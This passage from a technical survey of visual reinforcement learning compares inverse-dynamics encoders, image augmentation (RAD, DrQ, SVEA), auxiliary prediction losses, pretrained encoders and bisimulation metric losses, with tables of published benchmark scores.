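| Reconstructing the image | 20.8 | 82.2 |

The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. It beat the image-based methods by much more than AC-State beat it, so most of the benefit here came from predicting actions at all.

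A second test had nine agents, each in its own maze. The learner controlled one of them, and some of its actions sent that agent back to the start. Planning with the AC-State encoding, the learner visited all 68 positions within 25,000 steps, while learners with the image-based encodings visited between 20 and 25. When AC-State was limited to 50 codes, it explored only 81% of the positions, and it needed 80 codes to explore them all. Nobody knows the right number in advance for a new environment, though too many codes did less harm than too few.

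### Learning from a fixed dataset

A short list of codes suits nine arm positions better than it suits a running robot, whose joints move continuously. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) drops both the bottleneck and the input k. Its method, ACRO, trains a continuous encoding on a fixed dataset and then freezes it. A standard offline algorithm then trains a policy on the encoding without further interaction.

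On 12 datasets of simulated robots with plain backgrounds, ACRO averaged 415.8, compared with 363.9 for DrQ-v2 and 288.4 for a one-step inverse model. ACRO also scored highest when pictures or videos were added, and when the screen showed nine robots but the actions controlled only one. All methods scored lower in the hardest of these conditions.

Another comparison by Islam and colleagues shows that the benefit of looking ahead depends on what kind of agent collected the data. The columns give the average return after training on random behaviour, on the past experience of a partly trained agent, and on expert behaviour.

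| Input to the action predictor | Random | Partly trained | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and up to 15 steps later | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| Present and next step | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
| Present only | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |

Using a more distant future observation beat the one-step model only on expert data, where predicting the expert's action from the present observation alone did almost as well. These results therefore do not show that the distant observation itself adds much. ACRO's advantage is that it does not fail badly on any of the three datasets.

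"Controllable" covers more than the agent's body. In a grid world where the agent could push or pull a block, ACRO's encoding included the block's position, although the block never affected the agent's movement. The model also needs an object's position to predict how a robot hand will move between a moment before it grasps the object and a moment after. A one-step model can make its predictions from the positions of the hand's joints.

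One-step and multistep inverse models can both have trouble when the image shows the actions directly. If a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a one-step model can predict the action from the light without using the road. A multistep model avoids this problem if only the last action is visible, but not if the image shows a long record of actions.

### When looking ahead fails

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies errors in AC-State's guarantee. In its main counterexample, the agent starts at a junction. Going left takes it through states L₁ and L₂ and back to the junction, and going right takes it through R₁ and R₂ and back. The agent's choice of action matters only at the junction.

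After one step, the model must distinguish L₁ from R₁ to infer which way the agent went, and after two steps it must distinguish L₂ from R₂. After three steps the agent is back at the junction, and its state no longer reveals the earlier choice. However large K is, the model never has to distinguish L₁ from L₂, so AC-State merges them, and it merges R₁ with R₂ for the same reason. An agent in the merged left state cannot tell whether its next step leads to the junction.

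This happens because the agent can return to each state only after a multiple of three steps. Even without such a cycle, K may have to be much larger than D, the longest distance between two states. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are always enough when there is no such cycle, and that the number needed in the worst case grows with the square of D. For D = 20, the bound is 820 steps, and knowing a random first action would usually help little in predicting where the agent is that much later.

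Their repair, ACDF, adds a forward model g that predicts the encoder's next output, with the loss

−log g(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ).

When the encoder merges L₁ and L₂ into one left state, the next encoding is sometimes that same state and sometimes the junction, so no forward model can predict it reliably. Separating L₁ from L₂ removes this error. The forward model predicts the next encoding, not the next image, so it does not force the encoder to keep information about the video.

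With image observations, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 training runs on the nine-maze task. In a version with periodic dynamics, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases" because K = D is sufficient if the agent can stay put in even one state. In their simulations, however, the forward model also reduced the data needed when AC-State alone would have worked.

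In Lamb and colleagues' original ring, which has no "stay" action, the agent alternates between odd and even positions whatever it does, so this alternation is formally noise, like a clock. Merging opposite positions into three groups then leaves enough information to predict every action at every horizon. Transitions between the groups are also deterministic, so even ACDF need not separate opposite positions. The merged state is a correct controllable state by the definition, but an agent using it could not tell whether it had reached a ball at position 1 or was on the far side of the ring.

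### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, look ahead in a different way. With random data, the first of many actions says little about where the agent ends up, so they use only a one-step inverse model and extend its reach with the recursion from bisimulation. If ψ is the one-step encoder, the distance between two states is

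d(s, t) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c · average over a of W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d).

The action-bisimulation distance modifies the bisimulation metric by replacing the reward gap with the difference between one-step encodings, and the maximum with an average over random actions. A wall next to the robot affects its next move, so it changes ψ directly. A wall three steps away changes ψ only in states the robot might reach later, so it affects the distance less. In a grid world, the one-step encoder responded only to obstacles right beside the agent, while the action-bisimulation encoder also responded to farther ones, but less strongly the farther away they were.

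Rudolph and colleagues trained encoders on random behaviour, then used them to initialise ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid, a maze and a simulated house. Action-bisimulation learned fastest, and video backgrounds in the maze barely slowed it. Final scores were much closer, with the one-step encoder slightly ahead in the grid and the plain maze, and the two scoring 0.772 and 0.775 in the house. The longer horizon therefore reduced the experience needed more than it improved the final policy.

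ACRO did poorly in these tests and, with video backgrounds, gave similar encodings to images with similar backgrounds. Because the noise cancels, an encoder can drop the background without predicting actions any worse, but training isn't guaranteed to find such an encoder, particularly when the encoder has spare capacity.

### Inverse models in recent world models

Recent work adds inverse models to world models that predict future encodings instead of pixels. Such models can collapse by giving every image the same encoding, which makes prediction trivial. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) prevent this in *Sensorimotor World Models* with a one-step inverse loss, because a constant encoding carries no information about the action. In a test where actions moved one dot and another drifted at random, the encoding used only as many dimensions as the agent could control. They acknowledge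 that the proofs for finite state spaces do not carry over to their continuous setting.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the encoding into two parts. The first must predict actions, while an adversarial loss removes information about actions from the second. The agent plans with the first part alone. The paper compares this method with the sensorimotor model and with LeWM, a similar world model without an inverse loss. The table shows success rates on Reacher, in which an arm has to match a goal image.

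| Model | No distractors (%) | Two distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 86 | 7 |
| Sensorimotor world model | 66 | 10 |
| CF-JEPA | 61 | 48 |

Both inverse models lost accuracy on clean images, and on this task only the divided encoding became much more robust. On the other three tasks, the sensorimotor model did about as well as CF-JEPA with two distractors and worse only with more. Byrd and colleagues took the baselines' distractor-free scores from earlier papers, so small differences in that column mean little.

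Other variants change the inverse model's inputs or outputs. *MInCo* (2025) predicts the action from two images altered in different ways, and *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) recovers the whole sequence of actions from the first and last encodings.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent cannot move

The main weakness of this approach is that it can discard information that affects reward but is outside the agent's control. Suppose the ball lies in a random place in each episode and the robot can touch it but not move it. The ball's position determines where the robot should go. But if the training data come from random behaviour, that position does not help predict any action, so a strict bottleneck removes it. The encoding still includes walls, because they block movement. A policy that receives only this encoding has no information about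 where the ball is, so the robot has to search for it.

The guarantees do not cover this case. Islam and colleagues assume that reward depends only on the controllable part. AC-State's limit on the distance between states also excludes the ball's position from that part, since no sequence of actions takes the robot from an episode with the ball on the left to one with the ball on the right. PPE's list of paths, however, is useful even without its encoder. If reward depends on the noise part, Efroni and colleagues use the paths to explore and then train a policy on the full observations.

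Freed and colleagues suspect that this kind of information loss explains the low scores on Reacher-easy, but their evidence is indirect. DreamerV3 also did badly, although it learns by reconstructing images, which should not particularly favour what the arm can move. So did Deep Bisimulation for Control, whose training objective should preserve a target that affects reward. The scores may instead be low because the target is small and hard to find among the distractors. A direct test would train an inverse model on this task and check whether the target's position can be read from its encoding. Byrd and colleagues' Reacher results do not show whether an encoding would lose the target, because their agent receives the goal as a separate image.

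The training data also affects what an inverse model keeps. An expert's movements depend on where the ball is, so the ball can help predict them, and an encoder trained on expert data may retain it. The encoder may also retain a video if it influenced the expert, because action prediction alone cannot distinguish the expert's target from a distraction that affected its actions.

Rudolph and colleagues state that their encoder will not represent a goal the agent cannot affect. They let reinforcement learning adjust the encoder afterwards, and suggest as alternatives a separate channel for task information or ordinary reward-based bisimulation on top of the action-based encoding. All three bring reward back into the encoder's training. Adjusting the encoder with an ordinary reinforcement learning loss also lets it pick up features that merely correlate with reward, a problem that training without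 reward had avoided.

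## Fourth view: simple additions to ordinary training are enough

The first three views all give the encoder a special loss. Sceptics reply that it needs much less, such as slightly altered training images or a small extra network that predicts reward and the next encoding. Their best-known evidence is *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAD. The scores it reports for soft actor-critic after 500,000 steps on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks average 218 with unaltered images and 898 with randomly cropped or shifted images and no other change. The second average is almost the same as the 902 that soft actor-critic reached when it received the true joint positions and speeds.

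The backgrounds in those tasks were plain, so the result shows that altered images help an agent learn to see the robot, but not whether they help it ignore a video in the background.

### How crops and shifts enter training

RAD stores experience unaltered and changes images only when it draws a batch for training. For a crop, it renders each frame at 100 by 100 pixels and cuts out a random 84 by 84 patch. It uses the same patch position for all the stacked frames from one moment, so the agent can still judge speed from the robot's movement between frames. *CURL* (2020) uses the same crops and adds a contrastive loss that matches two crops of the same image. It averaged 847 on the same six tasks, so the extra loss brought no visible benefit over the crops alone.

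Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus developed a similar method, DrQ, at the same time in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020). They pad each image by four pixels on every side and cut out a random patch of the original size, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. They had noticed that soft actor-critic did worse with larger image encoders, a sign of overfitting. With random shifts, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well.

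DrQ also uses the altered copies to steady the critic's training. Kostrikov and colleagues call an alteration f, with random setting ν, optimality-invariant if Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state, action and setting. All altered copies of an image then have the same value, so the agent can average over K copies of the next observation s′ when it computes the critic's target:

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ)

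Here aₖ is the policy's action for copy k. If the critic's values for two copies are 9 and 11, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the target is 10. A single copy would have given 9.1 or 10.9. DrQ then trains the critic towards this target on M altered copies of the current observation, which pushes the copies towards the same value. It normally uses K = M = 2. With K = M = 1, it reduces to RAD with shifts.

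The averaging seems to matter less than the alterations. When Stone and colleagues tested agents without distractions, soft actor-critic averaged 265 alone, 836 with one crop per image and 808 with DrQ's averaging. When they trained and tested the agents with moving videos, changing colours and a moving camera, all at the easy setting, the scores fell to 98, 270 and 199. Cropping still helped, but not nearly enough to match the scores it reached without distractions.

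### Stabilizing stronger alterations

Shifting an image does not change what the background shows. Two stronger alterations are random convolution, which changes colours and textures by passing the image through a filter with random weights, and random overlay, which blends in an unrelated photograph. But simply adding them to DrQ can ruin training. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) gives two reasons. First, altering the next observation makes the critic's target vary at random, and the critic learns from its own noisy estimates. Second, training only on heavily altered images makes the task harder to learn.

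Their method, SVEA, computes the target q from the next observation without the strong alteration. It then trains the critic on both versions of the present observation:

loss = ½ · (Q(s, a) − q)² + ½ · (Q(f(s, ν), a) − q)²

The policy never trains on strongly altered images. It benefits from them only through the encoder, which it shares with the critic.

In one test, a simulated arm had to push a cube to a mark. DrQ succeeded in 76% of training episodes, but adding random convolution cut this to 13%. SVEA also used random convolution and reached 72%. With new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, the success rates were 26% for DrQ, 12% for DrQ with random convolution and 48% for SVEA.

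SVEA also did well on five Control Suite tasks whose colours or backgrounds changed only at test time. The table shows its scores averaged over the tasks.

| Method | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

The two alterations work equally well against new colours, but overlay works much better against video backgrounds, probably because blending in a photograph resembles putting a video behind the robot. SVEA's success therefore depends partly on anticipating what the test will look like.

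### Invariance chosen by hand

Each alteration builds in an assumption about what does not matter. The first two columns below describe common choices, and the third gives a task where the assumption would fail.

| Alteration | What the agent learns to ignore | Where this would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or shift | Exact position in the frame | Reaching an unmarked spot that only the camera frame identifies |
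| Greyscale or colour jitter | Colour | Choosing the key that matches a coloured door |
| Cutout (covering a patch) | Small hidden areas | Finding a ball small enough for the patch to cover |
| Flip | Left and right | Walking towards a ball on one side |
| Rotation | Which way is up | Balancing a pole |
| Random convolution | Colour and texture | Telling ice from dry road |
| Random overlay | Faint unrelated shapes | Noticing a faint obstacle |

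Flipping an image causes errors because the stored action stays the same. If moving right led to the ball, the flipped image shows the ball on the left, but the critic still learns that moving right is good.

Researchers often choose image augmentations by trial and error. For a benchmark of sliding-tile puzzles, *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) settled on greyscale and shuffled colour channels after preliminary experiments. The strength of an augmentation also matters. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* that scores on a running task rose and then fell as the crops became stronger.

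Bisimulation is meant to avoid this guesswork by using rewards and transitions to work out which images are equivalent. Hansen and colleagues describe their alterations as creating a bisimulation relation between an image and its altered copy. On this description, both approaches aim at the same kind of equivalence, but bisimulation requires the agent to discover it instead of having a person supply it.

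An advantage of supplying the invariance by hand is that it can add information missing from the agent's experience. When the background video always starts at its first frame, a metric loss has no example showing that the frame is irrelevant. Random overlays provide such examples by creating images whose scenery does not match the robot's progress. But the original video remains partly visible, so the overlays weaken the spurious cue without removing it.

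### Predicting reward and the next encoding

The other simple addition requires no alterations at all. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, added two small prediction networks to soft actor-critic and left out metric losses, contrastive losses, reconstruction and augmentation. If z and z′ are the present and next encodings and r is the reward, the extra loss is

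(z′ − P̂(z, a))² + (r − R̂(P̂(z, a)))²

P̂ predicts the next encoding, and R̂ predicts the reward from that prediction. Both terms have the same weight, and the critic's errors also train the encoder.

If the encoder records a video that is hard to predict, the first term increases and the second does not decrease. The two terms also correspond to the two conditions of the bisimulation relation. If this baseline works, it is therefore evidence against the need to train distances, but bisimulation could still be the right account of what an encoder should keep.

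Tomar and colleagues tested the method on six Control Suite tasks (cart-pole, cheetah, finger, hopper, reacher and walker) with driving videos in the background. It did almost as well with the videos as without them, and it beat the published scores of Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The training and test clips came from the same class of driving videos, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar scenery.

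The comparison with DBC is also less direct because the DBC scores come from the DBC paper, not from new runs in the same set-up. Without its metric loss, DBC is nearly the same as the baseline, apart from details such as a probabilistic transition model. Yet DeepMDP, which makes the same two kinds of prediction, did much worse than DBC in the DBC paper's video tests. The two papers reached opposite results with closely related methods, which suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the choice of loss.

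The ablations are more informative, since they change one part of the same agent at a time. Each used five runs per task:

- **No reward prediction.** The encoder collapsed to the same output for every image. The critic still carries information about reward, but Tomar and colleagues think it is too noisy early in training when videos are present. A contrastive transition loss prevented the collapse but still performed much worse than the full baseline.
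- **A linear reward predictor.** Performance fell significantly without collapsing. A walking robot's reward may depend only on its centre of mass, while choosing its actions requires the positions and speeds of its joints. A linear predictor may push the encoder to keep only the former.
- **No transition prediction.** Scores fell slightly on most tasks, with the largest drop on cart-pole.
- **Image reconstruction added.** Scores fell, as the encoder now had to record the video.

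Most of the benefit therefore comes from reward prediction, which needs frequent rewards. In a task where the agent earns reward only by catching a ball in a cup, Tomar and colleagues got robust performance by having the network reconstruct the robot on a black background. That requires someone to separate the relevant pixels from the rest beforehand, which the encoder was supposed to do.

### Does cropping help only because the robot is centred?

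Tomar and colleagues also question the success of cropping. In the Control Suite, the robot is usually in the middle of the image, so cropping removes only background. They moved the robot off-centre in one test and zoomed out to make it look smaller in another. The table shows normalized scores averaged over the cheetah and walker tasks.

| Alteration | Standard view | Off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
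| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

The error ranges overlap, and moving the robot off-centre lowers the score by only 0.04, so the results don't clearly support the paper's claim that the performance of cropping "drops drastically". Flipping removes no background, yet its score also falls when the camera zooms out, so part of cropping's drop in that test may come from the robot appearing smaller. The paper's explanation that cropping essentially amounts to having no distractors is also too strong, because an 84-by-84-pixel patch keeps 71% of a 100-by-100 image, including most of the video. A centred robot probably makes cropping safer, but this experiment is weak evidence that centring accounts for most of cropping's gain.

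### Do extra losses add anything to augmentation?

By 2022 researchers had proposed many self-supervised losses, whose targets come from the data itself. Li and colleagues compared 19 of these methods on six Control Suite tasks, with ten runs each and 100,000 steps of experience. The losses included predicting how far an image had been rotated, whether two frames were in the right order, and which action the agent had taken. None of the 19 methods beat RAD or DrQ. Eleven did not improve on the same agent with random crops alone, and some did worse than an agent with no augmentation.

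They then ran an evolutionary search for the best weighted mixture of losses. The best mixture did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ, even though the search had used the same six tasks. Predicting both the reward and the next encoding, as Tomar and colleagues' baseline does, was no better than predicting reward alone, although rebalancing the weights improved it considerably.

When a real robot arm had to reach a target, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, and crops alone did best. On seven Atari games, however, augmentation made the agent worse, and reconstructing the image was the only addition that clearly helped. Neither kind of addition is therefore a safe default. The study does not settle the central dispute, because its Control Suite tasks had no video backgrounds and its losses did not include a bisimulation metric.

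### The bisimulation reply

Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, adding metric losses to DrQ and testing with new videos. They object that augmentation works only for invariances known in advance. They also attribute part of the poor results of earlier metric losses to a flaw in those losses. DBC samples the two states' actions independently, so a state can be at a positive distance from itself, as in MICo. Entangled bisimulation uses the same random numbers for both states, so identical states get identical actions and predicted futures, and their distance is zero.

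The agents trained with two background videos and a moving camera, and faced 30 new videos in the test. Averaged over six tasks with five runs each, DrQ scored 289. Adding DBC's loss reduced this to 196, while the entangled version with reward differences raised it to 447. The gains were very uneven:

- In the ball-and-cup task, the score rose from 311 to 735.
- In the walking task, it rose from 142 to 472.
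- In the finger task, where the robot has to spin an object, it rose from 293 to 487.
- In the cart-pole task, it rose from 229 to 270.
- In the running task, it barely changed, from 145 to 146.
- In the reaching task, it fell from 613 to 574, which is within the variation between runs.

This is good evidence that a corrected metric loss can add to the benefit of random shifts. But it is not a fair test against augmentation in general, because small shifts do little to prepare an agent for new backgrounds or camera angles, and the comparison included no method that alters images more strongly, such as SVEA. Bertran and colleagues also tuned the strength of each metric loss and reported the best setting, which gave these losses an advantage over DrQ. Luo and colleagues later tested metric losses much more widely, across 370 task configurations.

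### Augmentation in 2026

Augmentation is now routine, including in methods that aim to learn their own invariances. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains with random overlay or random convolution, chosen with equal probability for each batch. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, calls augmentation fundamental but also considers auxiliary losses essential. For depth cameras, it recommends imitating real sensor faults, which requires the designer to know the hardware.

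The clearest recent comparison is in *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of unseen distraction. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, already predicts rewards and next encodings, much like Tomar and colleagues' baseline. It had the lowest average score of the nine methods on both sets of tasks. That makes sense, because prediction doesn't train an encoder to discard a distraction that never appears in training.

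VIGOR adds augmentation to TD-MPC2. It applies small shifts to every image in a batch and adds random overlays to half of them. The model is trained to use either kind of image to predict the encodings of later images that have only small shifts. A second loss pulls together the encodings of the same frame with and without overlays. The table shows average scores for seven of the methods.

| Method | Control Suite | Robot manipulation |
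|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 (shifts) | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 45 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM (another augmentation method) | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

Methods with strong augmentation take the top three places. HRSSM, the world model based on bisimulation, is at a disadvantage here because it was built to learn from distractions during training, and these agents saw none. Park and colleagues also found that applying strong augmentation to the whole batch achieved only 48% of VIGOR's Control Suite performance, so the augmentation needs a suitable training method. Replacing overlay with other augmentations preserved most of the benefit, so VIGOR depends less on choosing the right augmentation than SVEA seems to.

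### Pretrained image encoders

Another simple option is to use an encoder pretrained on a large image collection. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested this in simulated houses where an agent had to find an object such as a bed. They changed surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter, but kept the floor plan and object positions. The table shows success rates over 25 runs per agent.

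| Agent | Training house (%) | All changes combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93 | 29 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 93 | 34 |
| PPO with frozen MAE | 92 | 26 |
| PPO with frozen I-JEPA | 90 | 39 |
| PPO with frozen DINOv2 | 92 | 66 |
| TD-MPC2 | 99 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 | 99 | 80 |

MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are pretrained image networks, and "frozen" means that reinforcement learning does not change them. DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent greatly, while the other two helped little or not at all. Colour jitter gave no reliable gain, perhaps because it changes colours without adding new textures or objects. Even the best agent still depended on appearance, since repainting only the walls, floors and ceilings reduced its success rate from 99% to 89%.

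Earlier results on pretrained encoders were mixed. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the pretrained networks DINOv2 and CLIP into DreamerV3 and found benefits when the images changed severely. Schneider and colleagues had found that frozen features do not necessarily speed up learning or improve performance under new conditions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of how realistic the images are, whether the distractions already vary in training, and how the features enter the agent.

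The choice of encoder matters even when the scenery stays the same. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), policies for a set of robot manipulation tasks averaged 97.0% success with a DINOv2 encoder and 74.5% with a network pretrained to label photographs. On one group of tasks, policies with the second encoder succeeded only 37.0% of the time. The task could be identified perfectly from the encodings, but they lacked the fine detail needed to carry it out.

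*GIRL* (2026) attributes DINOv2's robustness to its summary of the whole image, which changes little with the background but responds strongly to the robot's posture. DINOv2 features do not guarantee this separation, since the planner DINO-WM also uses them and new backgrounds cut its success in Toso and colleagues' maze by about a fifth. With a pretrained encoder, researchers don't have to choose alterations for each task, but the encoder's invariances depend on the training images and losses that other people chose, and may not suit the task.

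## Does the bisimulation loss itself remove distractions?

Methods that train bisimulation distances nearly always use other losses too. In the published code for Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), for example, the encoder also learns to predict reward and its own output at the next step, which is most of what the fourth view recommends. Luo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these losses by comparing seven agents that all train their policies with soft actor-critic.

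| Agent | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | no | no | no |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | yes |
| DBC | yes | yes | yes |
| DBC-normed (DBC with bounded encodings) | yes | yes | yes |
| RAP | yes | yes | yes |
| SimSR | yes | yes | no |
| MICo | yes | no | no |

DeepMDP is in effect DBC without its metric loss. To keep the comparison focused on the metric loss, Luo and colleagues removed the exploration bonus and inverse model from DBC-normed, and gave SimSR one dynamics model instead of several.

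The agents trained for about two million steps on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In 20 tasks they received joint measurements with random numbers appended, and in 14 they received images. Counting all the noise settings, there were 370 configurations, each run 12 times if it used measurements and 5 times if it used images. Between 2 and 128 random numbers were appended, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 8. A harder version multiplied measurements and noise by one random matrix, so that every input number mixed the two. The image background was either plain or filled with a still picture, a video, or random pixels that changed at every step.

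### The denoising factor

A high return is weak evidence that an encoder has dropped the background, since DreamerV3 lifted cubes well while keeping much of it. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the encoder directly. For an observation x, they construct a positive example, which has the same task state but different noise, and draw a negative example at random from the agent's experience. Pos is the average distance between the encodings of x and its positive examples, and Neg is the average distance to its negative examples. The denoising factor is

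DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

Suppose changing only the video moves the robot's encoding by 1 on average, while the encodings of two random images are 4 apart. The factor is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. If training reduces the first distance to 0.2 and leaves the second at 4, the factor rises to 3.8 / 4.2 ≈ 0.90. An encoder that ignores the video has a factor of 1. One that records only the video has a factor of about 0, because changing the video moves its encoding as far as switching to a random image does.

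The raw input can score almost as badly. If the noise is 32 random numbers with standard deviation 8, two independent draws are typically √(2 × 32 × 8²) = 64 apart. If the measurements of two random states differ by 5, the whole inputs are √(64² + 5²) ≈ 64.2 apart, which gives a factor of about 0.002. Nearly all of a good score here therefore has to come from the encoder.

The factor measures how much noise remains relative to other variation, but it gives little indication of whether the encoder kept everything the task needs. For example, an encoder that records only which half of the floor the robot is on, and drops the ball and the joints along with the video, also scores 1.

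### Scores with and without a metric loss

The table averages the published scores over tasks, and the highest possible score is 1,000. The "measurements" column gives the scores with 32 appended numbers that have a standard deviation of 8.

| Agent | Measurements | Plain images | Grey video | Coloured video | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
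| MICo | 552 | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| Soft actor-critic | 502 | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| DBC | 304 | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |

SimSR clearly performs best on measurements, and RAP performs best in three of the four image conditions. DBC performs worst in every condition. Plain soft actor-critic performs reasonably well throughout, and on coloured video it beats every metric method except MICo.

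Grey video, the field's usual test, lowers plain soft actor-critic's score by only 21 points and doesn't lower MICo's. It lowers DBC's score by 225 points and DBC-normed's by 211, although DBC was originally promoted for its ability to ignore such videos. In the walking task with grey video, DBC scored 147 and soft actor-critic 650. With only five runs per task, some of the individual image scores have confidence intervals of several hundred points either way. Small differences in these columns therefore aren't meaningful, but the gap between DBC and plain soft actor-critic is large.

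These agents trained and tested with the same videos. When Luo and colleagues tested on unseen clips, soft actor-critic again lost little performance on grey video, so a metric loss had little room to improve it. Unseen coloured clips were much harder. All the agents struggled when they trained with one still picture as the background and were tested with another, presumably because a background that never changes gives them no evidence that it is irrelevant.

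RAP's lead on images looks like the best evidence for metric losses, but two details undermine it. Much of the lead comes from one task, Reacher-easy. RAP scored 972 there with grey video and the next best agent scored 314. Without that task, RAP averages 707 on grey video and MICo 747. The other detail is in RAP's settings. It measures the distance between encodings z₁ and z₂ as

(‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖²) / 2 + β · (angle between z₁ and z₂),

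and its published code sets β to 0.000001. The angle then contributes almost nothing, leaving only the lengths of the encodings to represent how states differ. Luo and colleagues remark that this "almost disables metric learning". The code also gives self-prediction and reward prediction tiny weights, while doubling the size of the encoding and changing the learning rates. RAP's success is therefore poor evidence for either view.

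### Normalization

SimSR has an advantage of its own on measurements. It rescales every encoding to length 1, whereas most of the other agents had no normalization in those tasks. For images, the other agents' encoders already included layer normalization, which replaces each entry zᵢ of an encoding with

aᵢ · (zᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation) + bᵢ.

The mean and standard deviation are those of the encoding's own entries, and training sets the scale aᵢ and shift bᵢ.

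Luo and colleagues added layer normalization to all seven agents on six tasks with the strongest noise. One of these tasks, finger/turn_hard, requires a simulated finger to rotate an object to a small target.

| Agent | finger/turn_hard, without | finger/turn_hard, with | Six tasks, without | Six tasks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 168 | 926 | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 885 | 917 | 776 | 772 |
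| DBC-normed | 415 | 473 | 520 | 570 |
| Soft actor-critic | 178 | 496 | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 207 | 335 | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 111 | 201 | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 98 | 96 | 226 | 312 |

DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, performs far worse than SimSR, but adding one normalization layer brings it level. The same layer does not improve SimSR on average, as one would expect, because SimSR already normalizes its encodings. SimSR also depends on self-prediction. Luo and colleagues tested a basic version of SimSR whose distances do not need a dynamics model, and its performance fell sharply when they stopped self-prediction from training the encoder.

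The table also provides a nearly direct test of DBC's metric loss. DBC and DeepMDP use the same dynamics and reward models here, and both train on the two prediction losses. With layer normalization, DeepMDP averages 790, while DBC, which adds the metric loss, averages 312. The metric loss seems to hurt performance, at least at its standard weight.

One possible reason normalization and self-prediction work so well together is that self-prediction alone can reduce its error by shrinking all the encodings, and normalization makes that harder. Normalization is not enough by itself, since soft actor-critic with normalization still trails DeepMDP by almost 250 points. In the harder version that blends measurements with noise, every agent lost a lot of reward as the noise grew, even with layer normalization, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well.

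### Training an encoder on the metric loss alone

The denoising factor depends on both the encoder and the data, and each agent collects its own data. To compare the losses on data from the same kind of agent, Luo and colleagues trained two encoders side by side. The first is part of a soft actor-critic agent with layer normalization and learns only from that agent's usual loss. The second learns from the same experience using only the loss being tested, and does not affect the agent's actions. When a metric needs a dynamics model, that model learns from the second encoder's outputs without changing the encoder.

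On the same six tasks, encoders trained on metric losses alone removed some noise, but an encoder trained on self-prediction alone removed more. Layer normalization widened the gap because it helped self-prediction a great deal and the metric losses only modestly. MICo's factor stayed low, as expected from its nonzero self-distances.

Luo and colleagues also trained the second encoder on both self-prediction and a metric loss, and its denoising factor was generally no better than with self-prediction alone. This is the most damaging result for the second view, because here the metric loss had the support it normally has from a prediction loss. Without that support, a dynamics model has to predict encodings that were not trained to be predictable, and its errors distort the target distances. Testing the metric loss alone could therefore be unfair to methods that use such a model.

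Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference either. This seems to conflict with Tomar and colleagues' finding that their encoder collapsed without reward prediction. One difference that could matter is that Luo and colleagues hold the prediction target fixed during each update and take it from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, a common guard against collapse. Toso and colleagues also found reward prediction of little use in a maze, where its error fell almost to zero early in training, and they dropped it. An encoder learns little from a reward that is so easy to predict, so the maze is weak evidence about harder tasks.

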